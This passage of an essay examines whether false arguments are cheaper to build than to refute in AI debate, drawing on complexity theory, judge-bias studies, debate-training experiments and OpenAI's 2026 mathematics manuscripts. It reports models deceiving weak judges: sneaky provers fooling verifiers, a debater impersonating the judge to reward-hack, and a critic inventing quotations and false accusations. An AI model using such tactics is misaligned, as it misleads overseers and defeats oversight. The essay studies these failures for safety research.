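This looks rather like a planted clique, and the judge would certainly care about it, but pairs of facts from the dangerous combination also show more bleeding than usual. About 1,000 patients have any given pair of facts, and normally about 20 of them bleed. For each of the three pairs inside the combination, about 39 do. Chance produces only about a dozen pairs this bad among all 124,750. The refuter can therefore test every pair, try adding each of the other facts to the 100 worst, and usually find the combination with about 175,000 tests instead of 20.7 million.

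The builder can't avoid this problem by using larger combinations. There are about 255 billion combinations of five facts, but the average number of patients with each one is only 0.125. As the search gets harder, the danger affects fewer people, until the records contain no cases that could serve as a witness. The builder also can't rearrange the patients to remove the traces, as it could when planting a solution in a logic formula.

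It has more control when it writes the disputed text itself, such as a law, a contract or a computer program. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, who never held elected office but drafted New York State laws that gave him enormous personal power. The legislators who sponsored and passed them didn't know how much power they were giving him, and according to Robert Caro's biography, a few key phrases were enough. Moses planted this flaw deliberately and it had great practical importance, but it isn't clear that finding it was computationally hard. A lawyer as skilled as Moses, with a reason to read his drafts closely, might have caught the phrases, and debate is meant to supply such a reader.

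### Effort that pays off gradually

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that an opponent who searches longer can usually refute a false claim to have found the best example of something. Suppose Alice examines 1,000 randomly chosen sites for a hospital and says that the best of them is the best in the country. If Bob examines 2,000 other random sites, he has a two in three chance of finding a better one, which would refute her even if it isn't the best in the country. With 10,000 sites, his chance is 91%. If he fails after a long search, her site is probably so good that believing her does little harm.

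Factoring is different because a refuter who has ruled out half of the possible factors still has nothing to show the judge. Methods faster than trial division make steady progress, but mostly by collecting data from which the refuter learns nothing about the factors until the end. The claim that the number has no factors is also completely wrong no matter how long the refuter has searched.

Some ordinary questions are also settled abruptly. A program may seem secure until someone finds the hole, and a conjecture may hold in every case mathematicians have tried until one of them finds a counterexample. But investigators of a bribe can build a case gradually, from a bank transfer, a changed vote and a witness who remembers a meeting. A builder who wants the protection that factoring offers has to choose a subject where partial evidence is scarce.

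### Arguments of a fixed length

The planted clique conjecture describes what happens as graphs grow, so it doesn't imply that a particular argument with 100 steps can hide a flaw. A random graph with 100 vertices has only about 200,000 cliques of all sizes, and a computer can list them in less than a second.

Even a short argument can take a person a long time to check. To find two statements out of 100 that can't both be true, a reader might have to compare 4,950 pairs. At a minute each, this takes about two weeks of full-time work. If the contradiction appears only when three statements are combined, there are 161,700 sets to check, which takes more than a year. An AI debater can make these comparisons much faster, so it may find a flaw in its opponent's argument that a human reader would miss.

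But a fixed length doesn't always protect the refuter. The 617 digits of RSA-2048 fit into a paragraph, and debaters can argue about a structure that nobody writes out, such as the tree in the 50% recipe. The builder is limited by the supply of hard propositions that fit the subject. Number theory has an unlimited supply, but there may be few about a hospital site.

### Refutations that people have to interpret

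In ordinary language, the refuter also loses some advantages that mathematics provides. Once the refuter names a factor of a number, the judge can settle the dispute with one division. A refutation in words is usually another argument, and checking it may take nearly as much work as finding it. If the refuter shows that a drug trial excluded patients who dropped out, the judge has to understand why this could make a useless drug look effective. The builder can reply that few patients dropped out, or that those who did were typical, and the refuter then has to answer that.

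Words can also change meaning during an argument. A "safe" drug may be one that passed the required tests or one that won't harm the patient, and the builder can prove that a drug passed the tests and then argue as if it had been proved harmless. Barnes and Christiano ran into several problems of this sort and added rules to deal with them. They had debaters argue about which of two answers was better, because it can be unclear whether a statement such as "the King of France is bald" is true or false. They let debaters put questions about the wording of a problem to someone who hadn't seen the debate. They also let an honest debater challenge the overall impression left by individually true statements.

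In AI debate, the remedy for words that shift in meaning has been to let a debater question an earlier copy of its opponent. This takes little compute, so ambiguity need not give AI debaters a lasting advantage. People arguing in public lack this remedy, because nobody can question an earlier copy of a speaker.

Barnes and Christiano also looked at debates in free text, without their formal structure. They found it less obvious there that obfuscated arguments helped the liar, because liars already had so many other tactics, such as being ambiguous, drawing attention away from their weak points, and deliberately misinterpreting the other side. This is direct but only observational evidence that liars in ordinary language may not need a computationally hard problem.

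The refuter may also know that a claim is false without being able to show it. An experienced doctor may recognize at a glance that a rash isn't measles. The builder only has to say that it is measles, but to convince a judge who has never seen measles, the doctor has to describe the differences one by one and may not be able to put all of them into words.

### Judges who err in predictable ways

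If people make predictable mistakes, a builder can use those instead of a hidden flaw. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 369 people, each of whom read one AI-written debate about a detective story. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers told both sides to keep to the facts of the story, then had one side's arguments rewritten to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies, or rely on information the reader had seen early on.

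The rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. Only 30% of the people who read a rewritten debate identified which side had used the technique. Those readers gave that side their verdict 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the readers who didn't identify it.

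Speaking first may have mattered more than being right. The first speaker won 63% of the time when accusing the culprit and 59% when accusing an innocent suspect. But there were only four stories, and each had the same first speaker in every version, so the particular suspects could explain part of the first speaker's advantage.

The study probably overstates what these techniques could achieve against a good opponent. Liu and colleagues left the other side's arguments unchanged, so nobody in the debate could object to a fallacy or ask what the jargon meant. They also kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. Still, the builder had to do very little extra work, since it only had to present the same evidence in a different style.

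Giving judges more time and sources may not help. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 106 freelancers saw an AI system's answers to questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, then researched them online. They became more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong. In an earlier experiment, an AI system working alone was right 75% of the time, while people who could consult it were right 69% of the time. When people also saw a short argument for each answer, they were right 73% of the time, which was not statistically distinguishable from the system alone. These experiments used older models and didn't include a debate with several rounds, in which an opponent could have pointed out the mistakes.

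Training can make the problem worse. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that optimization pressure concentrates an AI system's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. Suppose 10,000 questions might come up in debates, and people misjudge 1% of them, or 100. A debater that picks questions at random will rarely benefit from these errors, but one trained to win may learn to steer every debate towards those 100 questions.

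*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a partial remedy. The refuter may overrule the judge's answers on a small fraction ε of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the builder can then win only with an argument that holds no matter which ε of the answers are wrong. But someone has to decide which set of questions the fraction is measured over. People may be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, while a debate may consist almost entirely of strange questions from that 1%.

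The remedy can also hurt the honest side. A reader noted that any one topic makes up only a tiny share of possible questions, so the refuter might use its allowance to overrule every answer relevant to the debate. The reader also asked how anyone could measure ε when nobody knows the right answers. UK AISI suggested spending more on careful answers to a sample of questions, or raising ε until debate stops being useful and then reducing it slightly.

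### Brandolini's claim

Many people already believe that falsehoods are easier to make than to refute. In January 2013, the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini wrote that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it, a claim that became known as Brandolini's law, or the bullshit asymmetry principle. He had been reading Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* just before watching a journalist and the former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi attack each other on television. Effectiviology's *Brandolini's Law* calls the principle a general observation rather than an empirical fact, and proposes the weaker version that bullshit often takes more energy to refute than to create.

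In *bullshit asymmetry principle* (2019), the statistician Andrew Gelman discusses when the principle holds. He suggests one cause of the asymmetry is a difference in standards of evidence. A single odd experiment was enough to draw attention to cold fusion, but finding out what had gone wrong took a lot of work. Another cause is that people who bullshit may attack their critics, who then decide that refuting them isn't worth the trouble.

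One of Gelman's readers added that refuting a barely significant result probably requires a much larger sample than producing it did. Suppose a small trial reports a barely significant benefit from a drug that does nothing. A new trial needs about twice as many patients to have an 80% chance of ruling out a benefit of the reported size, and about eight times as many to have the same chance of ruling out a benefit half as large. Such results are also easy to produce. Li and colleagues mention researchers who calculate hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then analyse the most surprising one. With 200 subgroups and the usual 5% threshold, about ten will look significant by chance.

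There are also clear exceptions. Another reader pointed out that mathematicians quickly dismiss most false proofs of famous problems. Gelman agreed that critics had discredited the food researcher Brian Wansink with much less effort than Wansink had put into decades of work. Others replied that the effort of refutation should include correcting everyone who believed Wansink's findings.

People may also overestimate the ratio because they notice only the falsehoods that catch on. Suppose people make 1,000 false claims, spending an hour on each, and ten of them become popular and take 50 hours each to refute. Anyone who looks only at those ten sees a ratio of 50 to 1. But the refuters spent only 500 hours in total, half as long as the builders, because they could ignore the other 990 claims.

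Much of the support for Brandolini's claim comes from how falsehoods spread. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) notes that fake news is easy to produce, attracts more attention than the truth and spreads faster. A correction has to match this speed and scale, and it fails if it doesn't reach the people who believed the original story. In AI debate, the same judge hears both sides, so the refuter doesn't have to track down the people who heard the falsehood.

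How much work the refuter must do also depends on what the judge requires. Gelman observes that it would be hard or impossible to prove that beautiful parents aren't more likely to have daughters, but fairly easy to show that there is only weak evidence that they are. If the builder has to support its claims, the refuter can often do the easier task of showing that the support is weak.

Even if Brandolini's figure of ten were right, a developer could offset it by giving the refuter ten times the builder's computing power, whereas no fixed multiple is enough for factoring. Brandolini's claim is therefore evidence that refuting falsehoods often takes a lot of effort, but not that the ratio of the refuter's effort to the builder's grows without limit.

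### The properties compared

The table shows which properties of the mathematical models carry over to arguments in words, and which side benefits where they don't.

| Property of the models | Does it carry over to words? | Who gains if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing marks the hard step | Partly. Famous hard problems stand out, but the steps in the physics arguments didn't | Refuter |
| The parts of the structure are independent, so a flaw leaves few traces | Rarely. Exceptions include private events, small errors and predictions | Refuter |
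| The claim in dispute depends on the hard problem | Sometimes, especially in texts that the builder wrote | Refuter |
| Partial effort achieves nothing | Only for some questions, such as whether a program has a security hole | Refuter |
| The builder can make the problem as large as it likes | Only if the subject supplies enough hard propositions | Refuter |
| The judge can check a refutation mechanically | Seldom | Builder |
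| Terms keep one meaning | Not without rules such as questioning a copy | Builder |
| The judge makes no systematic errors | No | Whichever side exploits the errors, which can make lies cheap |
| A refuter who knows the flaw can show it to the judge | Often not, if the knowledge comes from experience | Builder |

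## Third dispute: what making and finding errors costs in practice

Brandolini based his factor of ten on impression rather than measurement. Experiments with language models could measure the ratio, because researchers can count how much computation one model uses to write a misleading argument and how much another uses to find the flaw. So far, researchers have mostly measured only one of these amounts or a related quantity, such as how often a judge makes mistakes.

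### Training a model to mislead

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, measured something close to the work needed to make a convincing error. At OpenAI, they used models from the GPT-4 family and school mathematics problems with known answers. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scored how convincing they were. The researchers rewarded the prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepted half the time, and the other half they told it to be "sneaky" and rewarded it for wrong solutions that passed. In each new round, they trained a verifier on solutions from all the earlier rounds.

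The experiment measures how hard it is to deceive the verifier by counting the training steps a sneaky prover needs before its wrong solutions score as high as correct ones. This number rose over the rounds. Some attacks kept succeeding until round 4 when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but when it had about a hundredth, none succeeded after the initial round, even with 8,000 training steps.

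Finding errors that fool the verifier therefore took more training steps once the verifier had learned from earlier ones. But the researchers tried only three kinds of attack, and they say their tests are far from complete. The number of training steps also doesn't measure the computation needed for each misleading solution, because a prover that has learned to fool the verifier can then write any number of them, each with about as much computation as an honest one.

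The flaws also became subtler. Early sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones might contain a single sentence wrongly translated into an equation. GPT-4, a stronger model, could still find the flaw by rating short passages of these solutions separately, and it gave the worst passage a very low score. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, became worse at spotting the wrong ones, although the researchers describe that pilot study as potentially flawed.

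Checking can become harder even if nobody rewards deception. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to get the right answer, its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors judged them less accurately and more slowly than solutions from the untrained model.

### Finding an error and convincing the judge

The OpenAI experiment had no opponent to point out flaws. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, added one. It used competition-style math problems, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. In the simplest version, the stronger model, called Alice, writes a solution and the judge decides whether her final answer is right. In the debate version, Bob, the same model as Alice with different instructions, criticizes the solution before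 the judge decides. The researchers knew the right answers but trained the debaters only on the judge's verdicts.

Without Bob, Alice learned to cheat by writing comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions included them. Her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge kept giving her higher scores. With Bob, her accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so Bob closed about 45% of the gap between that result and Alice's peak without him. The gain of about two percentage points is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that the accuracy lasted.

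They also instructed Alice to give wrong answers. At first she did, sometimes clumsily, but by the end of training she ignored the instruction and solved the problems. Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving them was an easier way to win. If so, this supports Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least for problems the model can learn to solve. Bluffing would be most attractive when a model can't solve the problem, because it then lacks the easier option.

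Bob's behaviour was less encouraging. When the researchers didn't limit the length of his critiques, he wrote more and more and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. They had to cap his critiques at 150 words. When they weakened the judge by taking away its private reasoning, Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that he used bold type and capital letters to insist that her solution contained a catastrophic flaw. They worry that the cap may also stop him from explaining real flaws.

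When Bob attacks a correct solution, he becomes the builder, so the experiment shows that false accusations can be cheap too.

Another test separated finding errors from convincing the judge. The researchers trained Bob on a fixed set of solutions, using the true answers. He learned to say accurately whether a solution was correct, but improved slowly when he had to persuade the judge of the correct verdict. This may be partly because the judge had to rule on Alice's final answer, not her reasoning. A solution with a faulty step can still end in the right answer, so a judge who accepts that a step is wrong may still have to solve the problem to reach a verdict.

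Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, who used an easier set of competition problems. There too, solutions became more accurate while the critic learned to make baseless objections. In one version, the critic first said that the solution appeared correct and attacked it only in its last turn, when the other side could no longer reply. But the debaters could already solve most of these problems, and Wells and colleagues had limited how long the debaters could reason, perhaps to leave room for improvement.

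In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, letting Alice reply to Bob helped the weakened judge but not the normal judge. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that replies did not help in debates about code, logic and mathematics, where the critic was free to agree with the solution. Kenton and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues, who found that debate between models without special training helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

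An earlier study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), predicted that better debaters would produce better verdicts if their ability to refute arguments improved along with their ability to make them. None of these experiments tests that condition directly. Kenton and colleagues varied how much Bob could say to the judge but didn't limit his private reasoning, so the results don't show how much reasoning he needed to find a flaw, or whether that amount grows with the length of the solution.

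### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a set of mathematical arguments that were easy to produce and slow to check. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had written 722 papers on 372 problems. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most powerful chatbot service.

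That figure probably leaves out failed attempts. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. If each took three hours, the total was 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each of the 372 groups of results. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed the same omission in August, when OpenAI said it had spent less than $2,000 on each of ten earlier proofs but didn't say how many other problems it had paid to try and failed to solve.

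Checking usually takes much longer. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that experts typically need months or years to review a major result. OpenAI had faced this difficulty in February, when it tried the ten research problems of a challenge called First Proof. Its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review. Scientific American reported that experts began to question several credible-looking solutions to the challenge almost immediately, but would need days to check the submissions properly.

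OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 papers within a day. One had a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two relied on a construction with the same error. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the company revised 14 more papers to fix problems with proofs, statements, assumptions and citations. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says outside experts found the error behind the withdrawals, but Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems.

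Seventeen papers are only 2.4% of the total, but we can't infer much from this about how many contain errors, because errors go unnoticed in papers that nobody has read closely. At the end of November, Infobae was still citing the corrections from October. It also quoted Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the proofs that no computer has checked, which are more than half of the total.

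Some of the papers are also hard to read. According to Infobae, Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. The article's writer also asked ChatGPT about one of the best-known results and got the reply that it was a serious hallucination. That objection took almost no work to produce, but an expert would still have to check whether it was right.

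The release doesn't show how much effort it takes to refute a false argument relative to building one. Nobody designed these papers to mislead, and most of the experts' time may go into confirming proofs that are correct. Months of a mathematician's work also aren't comparable with hours of computation, since an AI checker might do the same work with far fewer resources. But readers of the release are in the position of a judge who can't wait for a refutation. They have to decide whether to rely on hundreds of arguments whose flaws, if any, are unknown even to the company that published them.

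### What a formal proof changes

For some of the papers, OpenAI also published proofs in the programming language Lean, covering about 42% of the main results according to Infobae. Someone has to write each proof in enough detail for a small program, called the kernel, to confirm that every step follows from the rules of logic. This resembles doubly-efficient debate, where Alice writes out every step, except that the kernel can check all the steps itself, without Bob.

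Whoever makes the claim does the extra work, which can be modest. Mint reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to solve a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and another 17 hours, about a fifth as long, to formalize and verify the solution. Anyone can then run the kernel to check the proof without understanding the mathematics.

A builder can't get a false statement past a working kernel by hiding a flaw deep in a long proof. It has to cheat in some other way. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists three things to look for:

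- The proof may add axioms of its own, and so assume something it was supposed to prove. A simple command lists the axioms that a theorem depends on.
- It may take shortcuts. The word "sorry" tells Lean to accept a step without proof, and some other commands rely on much more software than the kernel.
- The formal statement may not mean what the title of the paper says.

A computer can help with the first two, but a person has to judge the third. For example, in Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so the formal statement "3 − 5 = 0" has a valid proof. A reader who didn't know this convention might think the proof confirmed a false claim about ordinary subtraction.

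OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof led to a dispute of this kind. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge compared the Lean proof with the paper and found that they didn't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a different solution from the one in the paper. OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs. The team published its finding four weeks after OpenAI released the solution, so even a computer-checked proof can leave people with a lot of work.

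A larger dispute followed on 26 October, when OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense. The company gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who at first kept it private. After the committee released the Lean code, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a Columbia University blog, argued that the code proves a weaker kind of existence, which the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes. A later post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, observed that the committee's assessments mainly check whether the formal statements match the claims made in words.

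If the critic is right, the announcement could be misleading even if every line of the proof is correct. But the disagreement is now about the meaning of a statement much shorter than 1,147 pages. Formal checking has reduced how much people need to read, although they still need expert knowledge to read it.

On the same day, OpenAI also claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says roughly that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. Even if the proof is right, one-way functions could still exist, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still take far more than polynomial time.

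Lean does much less for a paper without a formal proof. If nobody has managed to formalize an argument, it may contain an error, or it may depend on an area of mathematics that nobody has written in Lean yet. Lean also can't check who deserves credit. OpenAI's ten results from August all came with Lean proofs, but Scientific American reports that experts who read OpenAI's paper on them found that two of the most exciting used earlier ideas without properly citing them. Outside mathematics and computer programs, few claims have a formal statement to check.

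### The missing dataset

None of these studies used arguments known to have flaws that neither side could locate. In *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, the UK AI Security Institute, which runs the Alignment Project, asks researchers for a dataset of debate questions on which a dishonest system could successfully use obfuscated arguments of this kind. It isn't clear that anyone has built one. A participant in the public discussion with Barnes thought that most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem, and hoped to see more datasets designed to look for it.

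Such a dataset is hard to build because the researchers must know that an argument's conclusion is false, yet a capable model must be unable to find the mistake. Factoring provides any number of examples, but judges can learn to recognize them. The physics debates of 2020 provide more natural ones, but nobody has established how hard their flaws are to find. A dataset can also go out of date, because newer models may easily find flaws that earlier ones couldn't.

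### Measuring the ratio directly

An experiment could build the dataset and measure the ratio at the same time. Researchers might start with mathematical statements that have been proved or disproved in Lean, so that they know which are true. They would give the statements, without the formal proofs, to two copies of the same model. For each false statement, one copy, the builder, would have a fixed limit of, say, a million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) to produce a convincing proof in ordinary mathematical prose. Everything the builder writes would count towards the limit, including discarded drafts, because leaving them out would understate the work behind its successes.

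The flaws should come from two sources. In the planted condition, the builder adds an error at a place it chooses and reports the location only to the researchers. In the unplanted condition, the researchers collect wrong proofs the model wrote while trying to prove statements it judged true. The researchers also include correct proofs, similar in length and style to the flawed ones, because a refuter that objected to every step of every proof would otherwise get a perfect score.

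The refuter starts with the same token budget as the builder. It has to name a faulty step and explain what is wrong, if possible with a counterexample that Lean can check. If it finds fewer than half of the flaws, the researchers double its budget and try again with a fresh copy of the refuter. If it needs four million tokens to find half of them, which is four times the builder's budget, the ratio is four. With 400 flawed proofs in each condition, the margin of error for a success rate near 50% is about five percentage points.

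The researchers should count separately the cases where the refuter disproves the whole statement without finding the faulty step. For example, a primality test can disprove the claim that RSA-2048 is prime without finding a factor. Such a disproof would be enough for a judge who can check it, but it doesn't show that the refuter can find flaws.

The researchers would then repeat the experiment with longer proofs. If the ratio is four for proofs of 10 steps and still about four for proofs of 100, a larger budget for the refuter solves the problem. If it rises to 40, the refuter's disadvantage grows in proportion to the length of the argument. If it rises to 40,000, arguments in words behave more like the problems in cryptography. The researchers would need to test several lengths, because two wouldn't be enough to establish a trend.

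Another version would let the refuter read the builder's private reasoning. This should expose planted flaws but help much less with unplanted ones. If it doesn't help with unplanted flaws at all, having a system debate a copy of itself, as Irving and colleagues proposed, offers little protection against honest mistakes that are persuasive.

The results would apply only to mathematics at first. Researchers could extend the experiment to computer programs with known bugs, and then to physics problems whose answers they can test in a laboratory. A laboratory test can show that a conclusion is wrong but not which step of the argument is wrong, so in physics they would need experts to agree on where the flaw is.

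In some cases the refuter would fail at every budget available to the researchers. Those cases would give only a lower limit on the ratio, but their arguments would be the most valuable in the experiment. Each would have a conclusion known to be false and a flaw that a strong model had searched for and missed, which is what AISI's dataset needs.
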